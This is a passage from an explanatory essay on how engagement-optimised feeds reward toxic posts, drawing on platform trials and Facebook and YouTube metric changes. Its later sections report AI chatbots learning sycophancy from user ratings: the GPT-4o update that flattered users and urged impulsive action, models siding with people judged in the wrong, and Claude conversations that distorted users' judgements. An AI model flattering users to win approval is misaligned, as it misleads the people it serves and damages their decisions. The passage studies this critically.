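| Likes, posts and reposts | −10% (borderline) | No clear change | Borderline increase |

Engagement fell mainly in things people do privately. Twitter users liked and posted about as much as before, but they visited less often and opened fewer comment sections. The researchers point out that a like is public and can look like an endorsement, whereas nobody sees who has opened a comment section.

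An index that combined all the measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. The evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. When the researchers accounted for similarity between the same person's days, the result for the three platforms together became borderline significant, although the result for Facebook remained significant.

To find out why toxic posts keep people engaged, the team ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. The researchers attributed this to curiosity. They also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts again. There was only suggestive evidence that participants wanted more money for a hateful post than for a neutral one. They wanted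 no more for a post with swearing than for a milder version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining.

### Moving partisan hostility up and down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how much political hostility 1,256 American X users saw during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

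The trial lasted ten days, and the extension changed the feeds only in the last seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for about half of them. That group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

In short surveys inside the feed, people rated how they felt at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100. Anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 when people saw fewer hostile posts, and they rose by 5.1 and 4.4 points when people saw more. Calm and excitement did not change. In a survey the day after the trial, the groups did not clearly differ in the emotions they remembered feeling on social media, so the effect on mood was probably brief. They did still differ in their feelings towards the other party's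 supporters. On a similar scale, people who had seen less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Hostile posts therefore do change how readers feel in the moment, which studies that count angry words cannot establish.

Showing people less hostile content on X had a small effect on engagement, which two versions of the same paper describe differently. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), reported no significant change in visits, time, likes or reposts. People who saw less hostility liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group, but the difference could be due to chance. According to ScienceBlog, the published version found that this group spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts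 in total, but reacted to the posts they saw at a slightly higher rate. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes.

In the preprint, political posts also got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A feed that favours engagement might therefore show more hostile posts partly because it favours politics. This analysis was exploratory, and the posts it compared differed in many other ways.

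### Random posts instead of ranked ones

Kalra worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok on an experiment with 8 million users that replaced the personalised ranking with a random selection of posts. Kalra (2023) registered the plan as *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, with the change scheduled for February 20 to March 24, 2023. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the results.

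Users in the random group saw 27% fewer toxic posts, mainly because those with more interest in such posts used the app less. Removing toxic posts lowers the share of a feed that is toxic, but using the app less reduces exposure even if that share stays the same. Suppose somebody sees 100 posts a day, 10 of them toxic. If she switches to a random feed that is also 10% toxic, but gets bored and stops after 73 posts, she sees an average of 7.3 toxic posts a day, which is 27% fewer.

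The removal of provocative content can't explain all of the lost usage, since a random feed also takes away the songs and jokes that a user likes. But Kalra found that users who liked toxic posts engaged more with the ones they still saw, and survey answers suggest that people moved to other platforms. Some users evidently want such posts even when a ranking doesn't keep serving them. Kalra also planned to survey users' well-being, but the abstract reports only exposure, usage and engagement.

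### Larger and longer trials

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 volunteers from September 2024 to February 2025. One moved posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning up the feed and moved insults and moral outrage down. Another only moved the first kind of post up. Of the other three, one added news, one showed posts that contradict stereotypes about each party, and one replaced political posts with ones that both sides should find worthwhile.

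Averaged over the five rankings, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Four of the five rankings appeared to increase time on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a platform has already found the ranking that is best for its business. People spent less time on Facebook in both this trial and the 2022 one. Results for X varied, with no clear change in 2022, a small loss in Piccardi and colleagues' published results, and a small gain here. A ranking that favours replies may not be the one that keeps people reading longest.

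Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, allowed a more complete test. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues with 2,000 American partisans in the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The researchers randomly gave each person an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, or one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters.

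The engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. But its users did not post, like or share significantly more than users of the other feeds. After the election, users of the feed that limited toxic posts enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-ranked feed.

This counts against the claim that outrage increases engagement. But posting, liking and sharing changed least in the 2022 trial, where the losses were in time spent, visits and ads. Brady's team also built its own ranking, which may predict reactions less well than a large company's ranking trained on billions of reactions. Bluesky's users lean left, so people on other networks may respond differently.

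### Did people feel better?

In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, the change in anger was easier to detect than any change in engagement. That would be a reason to remove provocative posts, since the platform loses little engagement and its users feel less angry. Results from other trials are less favourable to removal.

In the six-month trial, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. But participants rated their experience of social media slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved outrage down the feed reduced hostility between the parties without significantly worsening people's experience.

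Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that hiding toxic posts worsened people's symptoms of anxiety and depression. They followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, using a hiding rule close to the one from 2022. Symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations among people who had toxic posts hidden from them, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. A comparison group that had the same proportion of posts hidden at random showed no such increase, so missing posts alone don't explain it.

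Loneliness rose too. The harm was greater for people who got more of their feed from peers rather than from big accounts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers discuss shared topics. The researchers think that hiding a friend's angry post also hides what the friend is upset about. Most of the toxic political posts with a recognisable affiliation came from the user's own side.

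These results can be consistent with the fall in anger on X. A person may be calmer while scrolling but lonelier after six weeks, and pushing partisan attacks down the feed is milder than hiding every rude remark from a friend. The mental-health result still needs to be replicated. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being over six months. The 2022 trial also found none, although only 384 of its participants could be matched to the final survey.

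The 0.15 increase in symptoms is nearly three times the 0.054 fall in the 2022 engagement index. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two numbers measure different things in different people, but it suggests that a platform could give up a little engagement to help its users and still leave some of them worse off.

### What a small loss would mean

A platform can lose little engagement by removing provocative posts, even if each one has a large advantage in the ranking, because such posts are a small part of the feed. Suppose 5 of every 100 posts are toxic, and each holds a reader's attention for 2 seconds, compared with 1 second for any other post. Together, the 100 posts hold her attention for 95 + 10 = 105 seconds. If ordinary posts replace the toxic ones, the total falls to 100 seconds, a loss of 4.8%. But a one-step system compares individual posts, so it scores each toxic post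 twice as high as an ordinary one.

The 2022 figures for Facebook imply an even bigger advantage for the hidden posts. The extension hid 4.9% of the content, and time spent fell by 9.2%. By the same arithmetic, each hidden post would have held attention about three times as long as its replacement (1.8 to 4.5 times, given the margin of error). Some of the drop may have had other causes, such as people browsing less because they had no argument to check on.

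At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand ads, showing 2.3 fewer ads a day cost Facebook only about 1.5 cents a day per user. But that was 27% of the ads these people saw in their browsers, and few companies would accept a loss that large across all their users. A stricter definition of "toxic" would hide less content and probably reduce the loss.

A company loses more engagement if it removes provocative posts while its competitors keep them. Participants in the 2022 trial spent 1.8 more minutes per day on other social sites, where the extension hid nothing, and cut their combined time on Facebook and YouTube by about the same amount. If every platform removed such posts, users would have fewer places to go and each company might lose less. We can't tell from the trial whether people left to find the missing arguments or just something else to read.

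All the extension trials rely on volunteers, and none could change what people saw in phone apps. Participants in the 2022 trial reported doing 56% of their Facebook browsing on a computer, so the extension removed only about 2.8% of what they saw on Facebook. The extension may also have annoyed people by slowing the page. *Perception of browser extension* (2026), a registered follow-up, tests this, although pilot evidence led the researchers to expect no effect.

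A permanent change to everyone's feed could also have different effects because people would probably write fewer toxic posts. In the 2022 trial, participants' own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote.

Users also need about three months to adjust, according to the industry experience that Stray and colleagues cite. Theirs was the only extension trial that ran longer than that. Users in it spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook, compared with 79 fewer in the six-week trial, but its rankings mostly rearranged or replaced posts instead of simply hiding the toxic ones.

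## What happened when platforms changed the response they measured?

The extensions in the trials could only hide or reorder posts. A company can also change which reactions its system learns to predict and how much each one counts. Facebook and YouTube have both done this several times, often because people had learned to exploit the old measure. The companies explained in their announcements what they hoped to achieve but rarely reported results, so much of the evidence on outcomes comes from leaked documents and the press.

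### Facebook's rules against clickbait

Facebook announced a rule against clickbait in August 2014. El-Arini and Tang (2014) explained in *News Feed FYI* that headlines withholding the story got many clicks, so the feed showed them to more people and placed them higher. But when the company surveyed people, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article, and Facebook followed the survey rather than the clicks.

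The new rule relied on two other signals. One was whether people who clicked a link spent time away from Facebook or came straight back. The other was how many clicks the link got compared with likes, comments and shares. An article that many people open but few discuss has probably disappointed its readers.

Suppose Facebook shows each of three links to 10,000 people (all the numbers are invented):

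| Link | Clicks | Readers who stay on the article | Likes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait about the swimming pool | 800 | 200 | 8 |
| Plain report on the library's budget | 500 | 400 | 25 |
| Column calling library users thieves | 700 | 600 | 140 |

The clickbait gets the most clicks but ranks last on both new signals. The column ranks first on both because people read it to the end and then argue about it. The rule can separate articles that disappoint readers from articles that keep them reading, but it doesn't distinguish interested readers from furious ones.

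Measuring time spent reading may also penalise good articles. Digiday objected that it could hurt publishers that deliver news efficiently. By this measure, a reader who learns in ten seconds that a bridge has closed and then returns to Facebook looks the same as one who returns just as quickly because they felt cheated.

Facebook still valued clicks. The same announcement promoted one link format partly because it got twice as many clicks as links in photo captions. In 2015 Facebook began counting how long people spent reading articles inside the feed, even if they didn't like or comment on them. In August 2016 it acted against clickbait again, with a change that Fortune (2016) called very similar to the one from 2014. Evidently the 2014 change had left a good deal of clickbait in the feed, or publishers had found ways around it.

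### Comments, reshares and the angry reaction

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing the goal he gave Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Fortune (2018) reported that people would probably spend less time on the site as a result. Mosseri, who ran the feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would now favour posts that start back-and-forth discussion, and would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. He told publishers that posts people don't comment on or react to could lose the most reach. He also wrote that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

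*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reconstructs Facebook's formula from leaked documents. Like X's score, it was a weighted sum of predicted reactions, but Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the reader was to the person posting. Narayanan sees this adjustment as a deliberate preference for friends, even if it meant losing some immediate engagement. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, and the 2018 formula put comments in the same category as reshares.

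The change had the opposite effect to what Facebook wanted, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism, which drew many comments and reactions. They also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

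This is stronger evidence than the studies that compare posts by different authors, because the researchers worked inside the company and described how publishers responded to a particular change. It still doesn't show how much angrier the feed became or how much of the shift would have happened anyway.

In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the comment weight high. Suppose a false rumour has a 3% chance of a reshare and a 1% chance of a comment, while a divisive question has a 0.5% chance of a reshare and a 3% chance of a comment. If both reactions have a weight of 30, the rumour scores 1.20 (0.90 + 0.30) and the question scores 1.05 (0.15 + 0.90). Cutting only the reshare weight to 1.5 lowers the rumour's score to about 0.35 and the question's to about 0.91. The rumour drops, as intended, but the divisive question now ranks first.

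Narayanan thinks the 2020 change may have backfired in this way. He quotes a former social media producer at Fox News who said the channel deliberately posted divisive content to get comments. He is tentative because few of the leaked documents date from after the first half of 2020. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says the feed still predicts comments and back-and-forth discussion, as well as answers to a survey question on whether a post was "worth your time".

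Facebook counted the emoji reactions "love", "sad", "wow" and "angry" five times as much as a like. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that posts likely to draw such reactions were also more likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait. Facebook later reduced the weight of "angry" to zero.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the original weights. It argued that people choose reactions such as "love" and "angry" less often than "like", so each one is a stronger sign of interest. It also pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on which posts the feed promoted.

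That is true of the total, but a ranking depends on differences between posts. If a wedding photo has a 2% chance of a "love" and a report of animal cruelty has a 3% chance of an "angry", the photo gains 0.10 and the report 0.15, however rare anger is elsewhere on the site. Removing the weight for "angry" takes away the report's 0.15, but not what it gains from angry comments, which already had a higher weight.

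### Zuckerberg on content near the limit

In November 2018, Zuckerberg told reporters that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking Facebook's rules, Bloomberg's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Facebook Changes Algorithm to Reduce Viral Posts* reported. In a longer note, quoted by the blog Fulcra, he wrote that Facebook's research found this pattern wherever the company drew the line on what to allow. On average, he wrote, people engage more with borderline posts "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

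This is a platform's own description of a gap between people's immediate response and their later judgement, and the head of a company that sells advertising had little reason to invent it. The quoted passage gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the gap was or how many people disliked what they had engaged with.

If posts just inside the limit get the most engagement wherever the limit is set, a stricter rule would not remove the pattern. Zuckerberg called this "a basic incentive problem", according to Search Engine Journal. He proposed reducing the distribution of "borderline" posts more the closer they came to the limit, so that authors would lose reach by approaching it.

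This works only if the penalty outweighs the extra engagement. If a post at the limit gets twice the engagement of a mild one, the feed must cut its score by more than half to make the mild post the better choice for the author. The company also needs software that recognises how close a post is to breaking the rules, because reactions alone don't show that. Facebook would therefore still predict engagement, but lower the score based on its own judgement of the content, rather than measure a different response.

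### YouTube's move from views to watch time

YouTube's recommendations originally aimed for views. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* acknowledges that this favoured videos that attracted clicks, for example with revealing thumbnails, over videos that people went on to watch. In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, and in October it announced the same change for search. It summed up its test results as "less clicking, more watching".

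Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that the average viewing time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95 minutes, while the number of views had fallen. Softpedia also wrote that total time on the site had declined, whereas YouTube said that people immediately spent more time watching. Both could be right if people spent less time browsing between videos. The average view was 17% longer, so total watch time would have risen if views fell by less than 14%.

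These figures suggest that fewer people were opening videos and abandoning them, which was the aim. They are weaker evidence about deception, because the average would also rise if people chose longer videos. YouTube later said watch time had kept growing 50% a year, according to Business Insider, but a growing audience could account for much of that.

Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. The Columbia Journalism Review summarised another Bloomberg investigation, in which people familiar with the company said its leaders had put engagement targets ahead of worries about misinformation. These accounts come from critics and mostly anonymous sources, and they do not measure what the system recommended before and after 2012.

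In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations again to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In January 2019 YouTube said it had also been recommending clickbait less often, so the switch to watch time had not eliminated it.

By then the company had two further internal measures. One tracked total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people watching, but Bergen and Shaw found that YouTube had not decided how to calculate it. The two measures also affected search results, advertising and payments to creators.

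Likes and dislikes were also an unreliable guide to whether a video was worth recommending to a stranger. The five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes, because its audience agreed with it. Huge numbers of people clicked dislike on YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest the company's policies.

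### Learning over several hours

YouTube also tried to account for what viewers do after their immediate response. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that credits each recommendation with what the viewer does over the next 4 to 10 hours, with later rewards counting for less. A recommendation that nobody clicks earns no immediate reward. A bait video that makes somebody close the site earns little credit, because nothing follows it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen, say that reducing clickbait was one of the original motives for such systems.

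The published tests don't show whether the change worked, because both groups of viewers got systems with the same reward and the same horizon. The tests instead compared two ways of learning from old records. In one test, a correction for biased records raised the number of videos watched by 0.53% without a detectable change in viewing time. In the next test, a refined version raised viewing time by 0.85% while the number of videos fell by 0.16%, so people spent about 1% longer on each video. Chen and colleagues treated both results as improvements for users, although the first was an increase in videos watched and the second an increase in viewing time. The two gains can't be added, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, because each new version became the baseline for the next test. The system also supplied only some of the candidate videos, and a separate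 model ranked them.

The correction matters to any company that changes its target, because its records come from the old system. Chen and colleagues give an example with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old system shows the worst item most often and the best one least often. A new system that learns from these records without correction chooses each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best item then gets only 4.5% of recommendations, while the items worth 5 and 6 points get 13.6% each. A site that used to maximise clicks would have many records of clickbait and few of quieter videos, so its new system could keep some of the old preference for clickbait.

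To correct for this, Chen and colleagues weight each record by the new system's probability of choosing the item divided by the old system's probability, so rarely shown items count for more. In the live test, the share of suggestions from outside the most popular videos nearly tripled.

But they correct only for the current recommendation, because also correcting for later ones makes the estimates very noisy. So the credit a video gets for the following hours still depends partly on what the old system showed next. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on this work by extending the correction over several steps.

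Ten hours is also too short to detect a viewer's trust in the site declining slowly over weeks, though it is long enough to detect a viewer leaving in annoyance. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), listed on Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page, measures long-term experience by return visits. It explains that such outcomes are much harder to optimise because they are rare and depend only weakly on any one recommendation.

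A longer horizon also makes slower strategies possible, as the theory of horizons predicts. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put so much time into it. The researchers warn that such behaviour would be harder to detect than clickbait.

### What dwell time favours

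Different measures of viewing time favour different kinds of video. Suppose people watch 90% of a two-minute video and 40% of a ten-minute one. The short video has the higher share watched, but people spend 4.0 minutes on the long one and only 1.8 on the short one.

In 2012, YouTube wrote that some creators had responded to the change by shortening their videos to raise the share watched, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. It told both groups they were mistaken, because the system favoured videos that contributed to a longer viewing session, and padding could drive viewers away. The post is good evidence that creators tried padding, but weaker evidence that padding failed, because YouTube had an interest in saying so.

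A creator can also increase watch time by delaying what a video promises. For example, a video might promise to reveal what was under a swimming pool. If the answer comes after one minute and everybody then stops watching, the average watch time is one minute. If the answer comes after nine minutes, perhaps 30% of viewers wait for it and the rest leave after one minute. The average is then 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4 minutes, more than three times as long, although 70% of viewers never get the answer.

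Counting the whole session can reverse this result. If people watch six more minutes after the quick answer and only three after the slow one, the quick video has the higher total, 7.0 minutes to 6.4. If they watch four more minutes after the slow one, its total rises to 7.4 and it is ahead again. So session time discourages delay only if the annoyance reduces later viewing by more than the delay adds. This example shows that creators can have a reason to delay, but it isn't evidence that delayed payoffs became common after 2012.

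Strong emotion can hold attention without padding. Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video that he later regrets watching. TikTok users don't have to click to watch a video, so the recorded response can be even more automatic than the click that clickbait exploits.

### Which exploits shrank and which moved

The evidence that a change reduced the exploit it targeted is best for YouTube's switch to watch time, and comes from both the company's tests and average viewing times. There is weaker evidence that outlandish videos gained from the switch. For Facebook's shift to comments and reshares, the strongest evidence is that it encouraged a new exploit, because the company's own researchers saw publishers adopt outrage to score well on the new measure. Facebook's clickbait rule probably had some effect, but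 the company had to repeat it two years later. Cutting the reshare and "angry" weights removed specific rewards for provocation but left the larger reward for comments in place. Similarly, X's later boost for replies to friends did not change the score of a stranger's taunt.

Part of the difference may come from how much effort it takes to raise each measure. To keep people watching, a creator has to put something in the video that holds their attention, whereas an author can get comments with one insulting sentence. A measure that takes more effort to fake should be harder to exploit, though it can still favour content that people regret.

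Companies may also miss a new exploit because of how they test changes. They typically give a new ranking to a random group of users and compare how often those users return. Narayanan points out that such tests are good at catching changes that leave people feeling bad after a couple of hours, but that few run for six months. In one of Facebook's longer tests, sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year. Publishers' reactions are even harder to catch, because a publisher has no reason to rewrite its posts for a small test group. The turn towards outrage could begin only after Facebook had changed the feed for everyone.

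A company that finds a measure that works may still not use it at full strength. By late 2020, Facebook had surveyed users about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to predict their answers. Posts with more reach were more likely to be "bad for the world." When Facebook used the model to demote such posts, users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version.

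## Do ratings escape the problem?

A person clicks on a headline before seeing the content but rates the content afterward, which is one reason YouTube and Facebook added surveys to their rankings. The reader who clicked on the swimming pool headline can give the article one star. A system trained on ratings would then learn to stop showing her such articles, even if she kept clicking on their headlines.

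But a rating is still an immediate response. She gives it within seconds of finishing, while she is still amused, flattered or angry, so the earlier causal chain survives with a rating at the end instead of a click:

item → momentary state → rating now

Users also rate content before they know its consequences. Suppose an advice column persuades a woman that her sister has been taking advantage of her and that she should confront her sister tonight. She may give the column five stars, phone her sister an hour later, and regret both by morning. Asking her to wait half an hour before rating would let her temper cool, but she still wouldn't know how the call went.

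### Systems that write what people score

A recommender can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so training can push the wording itself towards whatever scores better. Chatbot training also closely fits the definition of a one-step objective, because a company can score each answer separately without finding out what the user does with it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline a common training method. People compare answers, and developers train a *preference model* to predict which answer people will prefer. The standard formula is

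P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score the preference model gives an answer. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. The chatbot then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the people who compared the answers tended to prefer praise, the preference model scores praise higher and the chatbot learns to give it. The result is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

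Meta has used the same method to write advertisements, with clicks in place of human comparisons. Its tool on Facebook takes a text that an advertiser has written, such as a bookshop's invitation to visit, and suggests variations. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the company trained it. They collected about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text and counted the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. The resulting model picked the more-clicked text in only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They then trained a language model to maximise the expected value of

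r(text) − β × (drift from the starting model) − α × (length of the text)

β and α set the size of the two penalties. The researchers penalized length because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Even so, when training ran too long, the scores kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive, so the researchers chose a version of the model from before this happened.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this click-trained model or one that had only learned to imitate good ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, but a weak predictor of clicks was evidently enough to produce one.

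Clicks stood in for purchases, which are too rare to measure precisely. The study also measured how many times people saw the ads and how many ads and variations advertisers created. None of these measures shows whether the new texts exaggerated more, whether their claims were accurate or whether people who clicked felt cheated. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that creativity and tone were not part of the objective. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, and they may have rejected some clickbait because a shop gains little from visitors who leave at once. The rise in click-through rate could have come from clearer writing, which also got slightly more clicks at *The Washington Post*, or from more sensational writing.

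### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on these ratings. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

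OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Somebody asks whether to send an angry resignation letter tonight. A cautious answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.6 from the predicted thumbs rating. An answer that praises the letter's courage gets 0.6 and 0.9.

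| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Cautious answer | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The main signal prefers the cautious answer throughout, but praise wins once the thumbs have more than 40% of the weight.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the sycophancy, and none of them checked for it specifically. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

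The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same response that the new signal rewarded. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by flattering people would do well in the trial.

The company first changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let some users try new models early, and to block a release over behaviour or personality problems even when user trials look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

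OpenAI's admission that immediate ratings helped to spoil its own product is strong evidence that the problem occurs in practice. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. The company did not report a comparison in which only the thumbs signal differed.

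### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people rate flattering advice more highly and how it affects them. They first found that 11 models approved of users' actions, on average, 49% more often than people did.

One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In an example from KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), the poster had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Forum users judged that visitors should take their rubbish home, but an AI replied that hanging it on a tree was perfectly reasonable.

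The 51% alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering the author or judging poorly. They had to choose between two verdicts, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, so a model that answered at random would have sided with the author about half the time. On another set of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time, but this excludes replies that took no clear side, which made up more than three quarters of the total for a typical model.

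The experiments on people are more informative. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, always on the side that the forum had judged to be wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

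Afterwards, participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were among people who got the approving reply.

| Question | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right were you? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Would you apologise or make amends? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
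| How good was the response? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would you ask again about something similar? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave better ratings to the advice that made them less willing to repair the conflict. In messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving advice. A system trained on the quality ratings would learn to give approving advice.

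The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies caused these differences. But the experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap in ratings may come from people's dislike of being told off, and some of the gap in willingness to apologise may come from the disapproving chatbot pushing people to do so. In the imagined disputes, outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, straight after the exchange.

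In the earlier example of the news app, a longer horizon could help because bait reduced the app's later clicks. But flattery seems to make people want to return, as the last row of the table shows, so a company that rewarded return visits might have a further reason to flatter. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told KIOS that chatbots and social media both drive engagement through personalised feedback loops. Finding out whether flattered users do come back more often, and for how long, would take a longer study.

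### Ratings and regret in real conversations

Sharma and three colleagues (two of the four are from Anthropic) looked for similar patterns in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They call a conversation *disempowering* if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, or leads her to make value judgements that are not really her own or to act against her values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, the potential is high if Claude confirms a delusion, decides for the user whether her partner is a bad person, or writes every message she sends to him.

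Severe cases were rare in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The users had usually asked for these responses, with questions such as whether they were in the wrong or what they should say.

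The researchers looked at how people rated such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000, all with a thumbs up or thumbs down, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than conversations did on average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

The share of thumbs up was well below average where the transcript suggested that harm had followed, with users seeming to have acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that was not theirs. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it at once, saying that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

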